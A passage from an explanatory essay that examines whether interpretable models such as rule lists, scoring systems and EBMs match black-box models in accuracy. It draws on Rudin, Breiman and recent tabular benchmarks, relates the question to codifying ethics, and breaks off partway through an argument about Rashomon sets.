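# Do interpretable models lose accuracy against black boxes, and what does the answer mean for codifying ethics?

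## What did Cynthia Rudin claim, and what do the terms mean?

Many people believe that machine learning, in which programs learn from past examples to make predictions, involves an accuracy–interpretability trade-off. They think the models that predict best are also the hardest to understand, so anyone who insists on an understandable model must accept more mistakes. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called this a myth. She was thinking of courts and hospitals, where a wrong prediction can lead to years in prison or a missed diagnosis. Her claim also bears on the old question in moral philosophy of whether anyone could write down what is right as a set of rules, because a model that a person can follow is much like a set of rules.

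### Features, labels and held-out tests

Suppose the staff of a town library want to predict which loans will come back late. They have records of 1,000 past loans. Each record gives the number of pages in the book, how often the borrower had been late before, and whether the loan ran over a school holiday. These are the features. Each record also gives the label, which is whether the book came back late. A predictive model is any procedure that turns a loan's features into a guess at its label. The staff search for the procedure that makes the fewest errors on 800 of the loans. This search is called training. They use the other 200 loans only at the end, as a held-out test, because a procedure that had merely memorised the 800 would make no errors on them but wouldn't help predict new ones.

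Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the model labels correctly. If it gets 170 of the 200 books right, its accuracy is 85%. If 160 of those books came back on time, that is only five points better than a model that always answers "on time", which would score 80%. Accuracy also measures only agreement with the labels, and the labels may be wrong. Suppose the staff empty the returns box only on Mondays, so the records show every weekend return as late. A model that matches those records perfectly has 100% accuracy, even though it labels borrowers as late when they returned their books on time over the weekend.

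Many models give each case a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these models with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In the loan example, the AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen late loan a higher score than a randomly chosen one paid on time. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. Always predicting "on time" does no better than guessing, because it gives every loan the same score.

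An interpretable model is constrained in form so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. For the library it might be a single rule (predict "late" if the borrower has been late twice before) or a sum of points. A generalized additive model, or GAM, is more flexible. It has one curve for each feature, and its output is the sum of the values read from the curves. A black box is either a model too complicated for anyone to follow, such as several hundred decision trees that vote, or a model whose owner keeps its workings secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, is secret, but Rudin thinks from its documentation that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The trade-off concerns only complicated models, since keeping a formula secret doesn't change how well it predicts.

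In the experiments of *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a GAM performed slightly worse than a black box, with an AUROC of 0.900 compared to 0.917. Out of 1,000 random pairs, the black box would put about 17 more in the right order than the GAM.

### The 2019 claim and its hedges

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) denied that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. People tend to drop "necessarily" when they repeat the claim. She said that with structured data, after some preparation, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods, such as deep neural networks, and simple ones, such as logistic regression. Structured data sit in a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. Logistic regression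 adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability.

Rudin was more careful about images. She granted that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and argued only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. She also allowed that some high-stakes decision might need a complete black box, but wrote that she had not met one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and financial risk. She builds interpretable models for a living, mostly from tabular data, so her experience deserves some weight, but it is not a survey.

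Rudin was directly criticizing a common practice in which researchers keep a black box, fit a second, simpler model to its outputs, and offer that model as the explanation. The simpler model's fidelity is how often it agrees with the black box, not how often it matches the real labels. An explanation with 90% fidelity misdescribes the black box in one case out of ten, and nobody knows in advance which cases those are. Rudin pointed out that if fidelity were perfect, one could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. The practice makes sense only if the black box predicts better than any model a person could follow, so the case for it depends on there being a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

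Rudin thought people believed in the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on poor evidence. Her example was a figure that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, printed in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI. The figure shows learning methods along a smooth slope, with accuracy falling as explainability rises. Its axes have no numbers, and it isn't based on data. She added that even a chart with numbers could easily be unfair, for example if it compared a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and attributed the difference to interpretability. The January 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* still includes a figure of model families in which accuracy rises as interpretability falls, and presents this as the general tendency.

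Rudin went further and argued that interpretability can raise accuracy. She drew this argument from a project she joined in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The team had trouble tickets typed by dispatchers, records of electrical cables going back to the late nineteenth century, and results from a new inspection programme. On any fixed version of this data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Looking back in 2025, she said that the complex methods had brought no improvement over logistic regression. The simple models helped because the power engineers could read them. The engineers noticed things that made no sense, and their comments led the team to errors in the dataset and to false assumptions about where the data came from. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use only a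 few features.

The story is persuasive about how such work goes, but it does not quite show that the final model had to be simple, because anybody could also train a black box on the repaired data. The benefit came from having a readable model while the data were still bad. Rudin's case for a gain in accuracy therefore rests on comparing whole ways of working, rather than models on a fixed dataset.

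### Breiman, Hoadley and the Occam dilemma

The dispute is older than deep learning. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman urged his fellow statisticians to judge models by how well they predict new cases, and warned that this would mean giving up simplicity. He called the conflict the "Occam dilemma", after the medieval principle of preferring the simpler account. Breiman had invented methods on both sides of it. CART, from 1984, grows a single decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their votes. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

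In his results, a single tree misidentified 12.4% of letters of the alphabet in the test data, and a forest misidentified 3.4%. On breast cancer data, the tree was wrong 5.9% of the time and the forest 2.9%. On diabetes data they were nearly tied, at 25.3% and 24.2%.

One of Breiman's examples is also less one-sided than he made it. He predicted survival for 155 hepatitis patients using 19 features, such as blood tests and symptoms. The forest had an error rate of 12.3%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression and 20.6% for guessing that everyone survives. But Breiman also reported that logistic regression on a single well-chosen feature had an error rate of 15.7%, better than with all 19, and a forest on that feature alone had 14.3%. A forest with a single input can be drawn as a curve on paper, so this readable model was only two percentage points worse than the full forest, or about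 three patients. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since Breiman picked the feature after looking at all the data. He needed a forest to find the feature, which fits Rudin's view that black boxes are useful in developing interpretable models.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, replied to Breiman in the same issue. His company's models were scorecards. A scorecard divides each feature into ranges, gives each range a number of points and adds up the points, so it is a kind of GAM. Hoadley had built one with 27 features and 162 point values, which he called the Fat Scorecard. He felt sure that it was missing interactions, cases where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, so he tried adding adjustments for particular groups of customers. None of them improved its results on the test sample. A colleague had earlier trained a neural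 network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the Fat Scorecard slightly beat it. Hoadley said he could not promise the same result for every dataset.

Breiman answered that the Fair, Isaac method was "an exception", and that in credit rating accuracy comes first while interpretability "can be finessed". Neither man had a count of how often each outcome occurs. Hoadley's evidence also came from credit scoring, which may have biased it towards his view. Gayler (2006) observed in *Comment* that the nature of the field pushes practitioners towards strategies that favour simple techniques.

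Rudin (2025) sided with Hoadley a quarter of a century later in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. She argues that Hoadley's result was the norm, and that Breiman saw a dilemma because he had compared forests with only two sorts of simple model, linear models and CART trees. Linear models can fit only straight lines, whereas a GAM can fit a curve such as the risk that a released prisoner will reoffend, which falls with age and then levels off. CART picks its questions one at a time, taking the best available at each step, and never checks whether the finished tree is the best of its size. A bad result from CART is therefore little evidence of how well the best small tree could do. Finding that tree is a hard computational problem that was infeasible in 1984, but Rudin reports that current methods solve it in seconds or minutes even for large datasets.

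This seems right as a criticism of Breiman's evidence, because the trees he tested were not the best trees. But Rudin has since changed the condition she attaches to her claim. In 2019 she said parity was common where the features were meaningful. In 2025 she says it is common where the outcomes are noisy, meaning that two cases with identical features can end differently. She connects this with an argument that noisy data leave room for many equally good models, some of them simple. The two conditions often occur together in practice, but a table can also have meaningful columns that determine the outcome without any noise. In that case, the newer argument gives no reason to expect parity.

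### Always, often, or with reasonable effort

According to Grote and Buchholz's *Shaking up the dogma*, a trade-off requires that one cannot have both of the things one wants and that choosing between them is hard. If a model exists that is both readable and as accurate as any other, there is no trade-off for that problem. But people on both sides shift between saying that such a model always exists, that it often exists, and that a competent team can find it with reasonable effort.

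Rudin needed only one good example to refute the claim that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate than black boxes. She didn't need to show that every black box has an accurate interpretable replacement, and she raised that possibility only as a "what if". One can construct a table whose labels depend on hundreds of columns in such a complicated way that no accurate model would fit on an index card.

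Whether it often exists is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which problems one counts. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The opaque models were more accurate than the readable ones, but the difference was limited. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes researchers at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who think one should generally expect a trade-off once neural networks are involved.

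Whether a team can find the model with reasonable effort is where Rudin concedes most. Training a sparse rule list, for instance, means looking for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Short rule lists are a small subset of all possible models, so the best short list can never be more accurate on the training cases than the best model of any kind. Parity is a claim about new cases, where a complex model's extra flexibility may not improve accuracy. Searching for the best short list is also much harder than training a black box, and someone with knowledge of the field has to choose the features. One physician who worked with Rudin spent months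 trying to build a scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped. Rudin replied that where the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accepts that equally accurate transparent models are possible for those willing to put in time, effort and perhaps expertise. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* concludes that there is still a trade-off, because interpretability requires specialist labour even if it doesn't reduce accuracy.

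The distinction matters for the two policies that Rudin proposed. Under the stronger one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. She compared selling a black box in that situation to false advertising, but admitted that too broad a mandate might drive companies away from useful work. The weaker policy would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A regulator can enforce the ban only after somebody has found such an interpretable model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to look for one. The weaker policy may well achieve more, because it forces the company to try interpretable methods and exposes a half-hearted attempt to public criticism.

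### A claim that cannot fail?

All of this assumes that people can recognize an interpretable model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call their models interpretable without saying what they mean, and questioned the assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. *No silver bullet*, a 2023 paper on explaining supposedly interpretable models, adds that there is no rigorous definition and that a widely accepted one is unlikely. If "interpretable" can be stretched to cover any model that turns out to be accurate, no result could count against Rudin's claim. The Fat Scorecard illustrates the problem, since a clerk could work through its 162 point values with a pencil, but hardly anyone could keep them in mind. In April 2026, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Improving Explanations*, described the trade-off as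 contentious and said that researchers seldom observe it in large part because there is no objective measure of interpretability.

Rudin replies that the definition of interpretability has to depend on the domain. For tabular data, having few features is a sensible test, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. The same test makes no sense for photographs, because using only a few pixels wouldn't make a model easier to understand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare interpretability with predictive performance. Researchers measure performance in many ways, such as AUROC, and choose the measure that suits the problem, but no one concludes that claims about performance are meaningless.

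The comparison is a good one, but researchers are supposed to choose their measure of accuracy before they see the results, and the same should apply to the form of the interpretable model. The claim that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes can be tested only if that form is fixed in advance, for example as at most seven rules or one curve per feature. When tested this way, the claim sometimes fails. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy.

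### Why this bears on writing down ethics

Codification, in moral philosophy, means stating what is right in explicit general principles that someone could apply to new cases. The uncodifiability thesis is the view that no such set of principles captures what a person of good moral judgment knows. Its defenders, of whom John McDowell is the best known, do not deny that rules of thumb are useful. But they think a wise person will keep meeting cases where she can see that the rules give the wrong answer, however many rules are added. An interpretable model is also a set of explicit general principles for new cases. Suppose researchers collect people's verdicts on a few thousand moral situations and train a short rule list and a black box on them. If the rule list predicts new verdicts as well as the black box does, then a person could write down rules that predict as well as whatever the black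 box has learned. If the black box remains much more accurate than every interpretable model anyone can build, the verdicts contain some regularity that the rules miss.

The labels in such an experiment record people's judgments, so accuracy measures agreement with those people. A rule list that reproduced every sentence an eighteenth-century magistrate handed down would be perfectly accurate, but it would codify his prejudices along with his good sense. A model's success therefore bears directly on whether rules can capture a community's judgments, and only indirectly, with further argument, on whether they can capture what is right. The uncodifiability thesis is that no adequate code of ethics exists. Philosophers have tried for centuries to write one and keep running into counterexamples, which shows that such a code is hard to find but not that none exists. Rudin's physician might also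 have said that his scoring system was hard to find after the first few months.

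## Do interpretable models match black boxes on tables of meaningful features?

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, the best interpretable models usually score within about 0.01 AUROC of the best black boxes. A gap of 0.01 means that, out of a thousand random pairs of one borrower who repaid and one who didn't, the interpretable model ranks about ten fewer correctly. Black boxes are often clearly more accurate at predicting quantities, such as the price of a diamond. The answer also depends on which interpretable model is used, because the term covers both a list of three rules that is easy to memorise and a sum of forty curves that is not.

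### How a rule list, a scoring system and a GAM reach an output

Rudin's best-known example of a rule list predicts whether a person in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching a table of past cases. It has three rules, and one reads them in order:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
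3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the model predicts an arrest and does not apply the third. If he reaches 24 with the same record, none of the rules fit and the model predicts no arrest. Rule lists always have sudden jumps like this, and it's hard to believe that a man's risk changes so much on one birthday.

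A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Suppose that everyone starts at −1, and that a person gets 1 point for having two or more prior offences, 1 point for being under 25, and −1 point for being 40 or over. (These numbers are invented.) The 22-year-old scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1. A standard formula turns the score *s* into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A score of 1 gives a 73% chance of arrest. A 45-year-old with no record scores −2, which gives 12%.

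People have built scoring systems by hand since at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess designed one to predict which prisoners would violate parole. It gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The arithmetic was easy to follow, but that didn't make the system fair. Algorithms can now search for the best whole-number points directly. Rudin reports that this tends to work better than fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights.

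A GAM uses the same formula, but its numbers come from curves instead of points that change in steps. The age curve might give 0.8 at age 22, and the curve for prior offences 0.3 at two offences. With a starting value of −0.6, the sum is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. The age curve can fall smoothly, so the probability doesn't have to jump at age 24.

In a plain GAM, two prior offences add the same amount at any age. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used modern GAM, can let that amount vary with age. It builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms that depend on two features at once. If prior offences are a worse sign in a young man than in an old one, the EBM might add another 0.2 for the combination of age 22 and two offences, raising the probability to 67%. A coloured grid can show a two-feature term, with age along one side and offences along the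 other.

### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use, takes more than 130 factors as input. The CORELS list uses only age, prior offences and, optionally, sex. Rudin reports that on the Broward County data the two make correct and incorrect predictions at similar rates, both for people who were arrested again and for people who were not.

The tie with COMPAS shows that courts are paying for something they could have for free. People often cite it as proof that simple models match black boxes, but it doesn't show how three rules would do against several hundred decision trees fitted to the same data. COMPAS is secret but not complicated, and experts designed it from surveys and their own knowledge rather than with a standard machine-learning algorithm. For a comparison with machine learning, Rudin cites two earlier studies of recidivism, in which standard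 machine-learning methods and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across many types of crime and many definitions of reoffending.

All of these models predict arrests, not crimes, so if police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct, the models can reproduce that disparity.

Short models leave less room for data-entry errors, a practical advantage that a held-out test can miss. Staff have to type in 130 factors for each COMPAS survey, and Rudin points out that if they get 1% of the entries wrong, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. Not every error changes a prediction, but Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes changed bail decisions.

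### Credit and heart attacks

The 2018 FICO challenge is a better test because the competing models were complicated. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to train a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable models and the black boxes performed equally well on this data.

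She was describing a contest in which her own team won a prize, but a later benchmark supports her. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets. One of these, with 10,459 home-equity credit lines, appears to be the FICO data. On it, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.786, an EBM had 0.799, and the best black box had 0.801. AUROC is the share of pairs of one good and one bad borrower that a model ranks correctly. The EBM, which replaces logistic regression's straight lines with curves and two-feature terms, therefore ranked 13 more pairs per thousand correctly than logistic regression did, and the best black box ranked two more than the EBM.

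*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab et al., 2026) found much the same at a larger scale. It used a US telephone survey of 442,067 people, 5.68% of whom said a doctor had told them they'd had a heart attack. The researchers trained ten models to identify these people from 37 other answers. The EBM scored 0.8430 and the best model 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand that a shortfall of less than 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM stayed within this margin against every other model.

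Fixing the margin in advance was good practice, but this margin was easy to meet because all ten models scored within 0.0045 of each other. Even logistic regression, at 0.8405, was only 0.0035 behind the leader. So the tie has little to do with the EBM in particular, since almost any competent method gets about the same result on this survey.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier work on this survey had reported AUROCs near 0.89. The researchers could reproduce that figure only by including two further answers: whether the person had been diagnosed with angina or heart disease, and whether they had had a chest scan. People often get such diagnoses and scans because of a heart attack, so these answers partly reveal the label. Removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best model and the worst.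 A hospital that compared a black box trained with the two answers to an interpretable model trained without them would wrongly conclude that interpretability greatly reduces accuracy.

### What the larger benchmarks found

Comparisons across many datasets deserve more weight than single cases, which are easy to pick selectively. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. The word "strict", like Rudin's "necessarily", leaves open how often interpretable models fall behind and by how much.

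Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a larger study of 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It included no black boxes, so it can't show whether there is a trade-off with them, but it does show how much the choice among interpretable models matters. On the 137 datasets where the model had to predict a number, the methods differed widely, with EBMs first and linear models near the bottom. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no labels, EBMs had a slight edge and naive Bayes, an old method, did badly, but the others were hard to separate.

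The study also bears on Rudin's complaint that Breiman's CART trees were not the best of their size. Billa and colleagues tested an algorithm designed to find the best tree. Its trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and predicted almost as well. On this evidence, a better search makes trees smaller but not more accurate, so a better version of CART probably wouldn't have caught up with Breiman's forests.

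The strongest evidence for black boxes comes from TabArena. Erickson and colleagues kept 51 of 1,053 datasets used in earlier research and dropped the rest because they were duplicates, were too small, came from images, or had other faults. They rated the models with Elo scores, where the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other, and set an untuned random forest at 1,000. RealMLP, a neural network, led with 1,569. The best version of the EBM scored 1,292, ranking 22nd of 44 entries (most models had three entries, with different amounts of tuning).

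A gap of 277 Elo points means that RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83% of datasets, but Elo doesn't measure the size of those wins. The size can be calculated from the scores that Erickson and colleagues published for each dataset. Thirty of the 51 datasets have yes-or-no labels. RealMLP beat the EBM on 23 of them, and the median difference in AUROC over all 30 was 0.002.

RealMLP is not the best black box on every dataset. Comparing the EBM with the best black box on each one raises the median gap to between 0.008 and 0.009. The gap is 0.01 or less on 20 of the 30 datasets and around 0.04 on three. This comparison is a little unfair to the EBM because it uses the test results to choose the best of more than a dozen black boxes. The gap for a careful team probably lies between this median and the one for RealMLP.

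The EBM did worse on the 13 datasets that required predicting a quantity. Its typical error was 14% larger than the best black box's on the median dataset, and 80% larger on one dataset. But it beat every other single model at predicting health insurance expenses. The table shows some of the EBM's easy and hard cases, from Erickson and colleagues' results.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best black box |
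|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower repays home-equity credit | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Whether a customer leaves | AUROC | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | AUROC | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Health insurance expenses | Typical error in dollars (lower is better) | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,508 |
| Price of a diamond | Typical error in dollars | 1,144 | 612 | 510 |
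| Loudness of a wing section | Typical error in decibels | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.07 |

In every row, going from a linear model to an EBM helps more than going from an EBM to a black box. Someone who compared only the linear model with the black box would therefore attribute to interpretability a loss that comes mostly from assuming linearity. Rudin made this criticism of Breiman, and these results support it.

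When a model is already close to perfect, a small difference in AUROC can be a large relative difference in error. On a dataset of Polish company bankruptcies, the EBM scored 0.964 and the best black box 0.981. The gap is only 0.017, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order falls by nearly half, from 3.6% to 1.9%. Erickson and colleagues report that, on average over all 51 datasets, the best model on each had an error 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 6.4% lower than that of RealMLP, the overall leader.

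TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model from 2025, won on the bankruptcy data. A tabular foundation model is a large pretrained neural network. It takes the labelled rows of a new table and an unlabelled row as input, and predicts the missing label without further training. TabPFNv2 could handle only tables of up to 10,000 training rows, but it led by a wide margin on the 33 datasets that met its limits, so simple models can fall behind even on small tables. Newer foundation models have come out since then, so the EBM's ranking has probably dropped.

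The benchmark looks reasonably fair to the EBM. Some of the researchers helped develop RealMLP or TabPFNv2, but they took the EBM's tuning settings from its developers. The EBM was also the only model exempt from the one-hour training limit, which could only have helped it.

### What decides the size of the gap

Interactions are part of the answer. An EBM can represent the joint effect of two features but not of three or more. Whether a driver accepts a coupon may well depend on what the coupon is for, where the driver is going, who else is in the car and what time it is, all at once. The EBM trails by 0.045 on that dataset, its largest shortfall on any yes-or-no question. (The data come from a paper that Rudin co-wrote, on learning interpretable sets of rules.)

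Billa and colleagues demonstrate the value of two-feature terms. An earlier study had found that IGANN, a rival GAM, could beat the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the reverse, and they attribute the difference to the earlier researchers having set the number of interactions in the EBM to zero.

Meaningful features aren't enough for parity. Engineers measured the loudness of a wing section in experiments, and five measurements of the wing and the air largely determine it, but the EBM's error is still 80% larger than the best black box's. Noisy outcomes help a simple model because they leave less fine structure for a complex model to find, and loans and heart attacks are much noisier than wing loudness. But noise isn't enough either, since nobody can predict very well which drivers will take a coupon, and the black boxes still have a clear lead there.

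Interpretable models seem to do worse when individual features mean little on their own. One of Erickson and colleagues' datasets uses 1,024 columns to describe each molecule, and the task is to predict how active the molecule would be as a drug. The EBM's error is 16% larger than the best black box's. This agrees with Johansson's comparison on drug-research tasks. Neither result contradicts Rudin's 2019 claim, which was about naturally meaningful features.

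Larger datasets sometimes give black boxes an advantage, because more rows let them learn finer patterns. This helps only if the data contain such patterns. In a survey of airline customers with 129,880 rows, the EBM reached 0.986 and several black boxes reached 0.995, but the heart-attack study had more than three times as many rows and found no notable gap. More data can also put a very simple model at a disadvantage. Billa and colleagues found that symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did relatively worse on larger datasets. They suspect that its strong bias toward short formulas kept it from using the extra detail.

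Erickson and colleagues deliberately left out the work that people do on features before training, and tested every model on the original columns. This keeps the comparison clean, but it excludes the sort of gain that Rudin's manhole team got from improving its data. If an engineer who knew about wings added a column that combined speed and angle in the right way, a GAM might catch up with the black box, unless the black box gained just as much from the new column.

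Nobody can yet predict which model will do better on a given yes-or-no problem. Billa and colleagues tried to do this from the properties of each dataset, such as its size and how well a single feature separates the two classes. They could often predict which of two interpretable methods would do better when the target was a quantity, but they mostly failed when it was a yes-or-no label. They were comparing interpretable models with each other, so the gap to black boxes may be more predictable, but I wouldn't assume it is. To find out, a team has to train both an interpretable model and a black box.

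### When one point matters

If a bank decides on a million loan applications, raising its model's accuracy by one percentage point means 10,000 fewer mislabeled applications, which is a good reason for the bank to use a black box. With the same gain, a clinic that sees 200 patients a year would mislabel two fewer, and it may be unable to tell whether the gain is real. In Erickson and colleagues' results for a dataset of 1,000 German loans, the EBM trailed the best black box by 0.009 AUROC, while a typical model's AUROC varied by about 0.02 depending on which loans were in the test set.

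The result also has to hold when the models are in use. Erickson and colleagues split their tables at random, so the test cases resembled the training cases, but next year's cases may differ. Bin Tareaf and colleagues checked this by applying their 2022 models, unchanged, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. The AUROCs of all the models, both the EBM and the black boxes, stayed within 0.002 of the earlier ones. This is reassuring, though one year is a short time.

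A person who can read the model may be able to correct it, and this can matter more than a point of accuracy. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many of them don't know the score leaves it out. A judge with the three rules in front of her could see that the current charge isn't among them. If she assumes that a secret score already includes it, she may give it too little weight. Benchmarks measure the model alone, so they miss errors people make when using it.

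An interpretable model can help researchers understand a problem without giving them a better way to fix it. At the threshold that Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, the EBM detected 89.0% of the men who had had heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women. The fitted model showed how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. The researchers edited those terms and adjusted the starting value for each sex, which cut the gap to about one percentage point. But setting separate thresholds for men and women did equally well, and that also worked for a black box.

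### Can a person still follow an EBM?

Most of the evidence for parity concerns EBMs and other GAMs, so it matters a good deal whether people can understand them. The EBM for heart attacks has 37 features and a curve for each, plus terms for whichever of the 666 possible pairs of features seem to help. A reader can see from a single curve how risk rises with age, for example, or read off every value for a patient and add them up. But the whole model far exceeds Rudin's limit of about seven things at once.

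Billa and colleagues distinguish simulatable models, which a person could work through in full, from decomposable models, whose parts a person can understand separately. They class small decision trees as simulatable, as a short rule list would be, and EBMs as decomposable. The close results against black boxes on the FICO and heart-attack data are for decomposable models. The evidence for simulatable models is weaker. It rests on examples such as the CORELS list, which was compared with a model that wasn't complicated, and on the finding that small trees were hard to tell apart from most other interpretable models on yes-or-no labels.

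Adding two-feature interaction terms makes an EBM more accurate but harder to follow. Without them, a reader can see the whole effect of age in the model from the age curve, but if ten of these terms involve age, she also has to look at ten grids. So there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability among interpretable models, even when the best of them tie with black boxes.

Researchers have mostly measured properties of the models, so it is hard to say how much worse the reader fares. Billa and colleagues counted the weights in linear models and the branching points in trees, because they considered human judgments of interpretability subjective and hard to standardise. Kruschel and colleagues qualitatively assessed the graphs that the models produce. A more direct test would be to give people a fitted model and a new case, and see whether they can work out what the model will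 predict and whether they notice when it has learned something absurd. With a sum of 37 curves, people might notice absurdities easily, because they can inspect one curve at a time, but struggle to work out the prediction.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a newer method that aims to get the accuracy of a foundation model from a simple sum. The method first fits a linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar past cases, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two linear models gives each feature a weight, and the prediction is the weighted sum. In 386 tests, the method trailed the foundation model by 1.1 percentage points on average, and it beat CatBoost,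 a strong tree-based black box, in 266.

Each prediction is therefore a sum that a person can check. But the weights change from case to case, depending on which past cases the foundation model treats as similar. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't explain why it treats those cases as similar. The method is interpretable in the sense that a person can see how the features add up to a given output. It is much less interpretable if one wants rules that a person could write down in advance and apply to new cases, because the rule for a new case doesn't exist until the foundation model has processed that case.

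## Why can a simple model be as accurate as a complex one?

Models that work in completely different ways often make about the same number of mistakes. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which features several models of FICO's credit data depended on. They scrambled one feature at a time and recorded how much each model's loss, a measure of error, went up. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18%, but that of logistic regression by only 2%. Logistic regression relied mostly on how much of their credit limit people were using, and scrambling that raised its loss by 23%. A two-layer additive model made almost no use of either feature, yet was at least as accurate as the other two.

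Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people describe the same crime differently. Rudin's group uses it to explain why simple models do so well. If a dataset has a great many good models, some are probably simple.

### Rashomon sets and Rashomon ratios

Take a class *F* of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and let *L(f)* be the share of training cases that the model *f* gets wrong. If *f̂* is the best model in the class, then the Rashomon set is

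$$R(F,\theta) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \theta \,\}$$

The number θ is a margin that the researcher picks. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the set:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio} = \frac{|R(F,\theta)|}{|F|}$$

Suppose the library staff have 1,000 possible rule lists for predicting late loans, and the best one mispredicts 15% of loans. If θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every list that mispredicts at most 16%. If 20 lists meet that limit, the Rashomon ratio is 2%.

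Nobody can count the models in an infinite class, such as all the straight lines that might separate two groups of points, so measuring its Rashomon ratio requires deciding how much weight each part of the class gets. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (Coupkova and Boutin, 2024) points out that this choice is largely arbitrary and that the ratio changes with it. A Rashomon ratio therefore means little unless one compares it with others measured the same way.

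### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, consider a class of complex models that contains a class of simpler ones. For yes-or-no predictions, one can take the distance between two models to be the share of cases on which they disagree. The argument then goes like this:

1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it.
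2. Assume that the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole ball of radius δ, meaning some model together with every model within δ of it.
3. The ball must contain a simple model, so there is a simple model in the Rashomon set.
4. If the set has room for ten balls that don't overlap, it contains at least ten simple models.

The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth, so that models with similar predictions have similar losses. Error rates meet this condition because two models that disagree on 1% of cases can differ in error rate by at most one percentage point.

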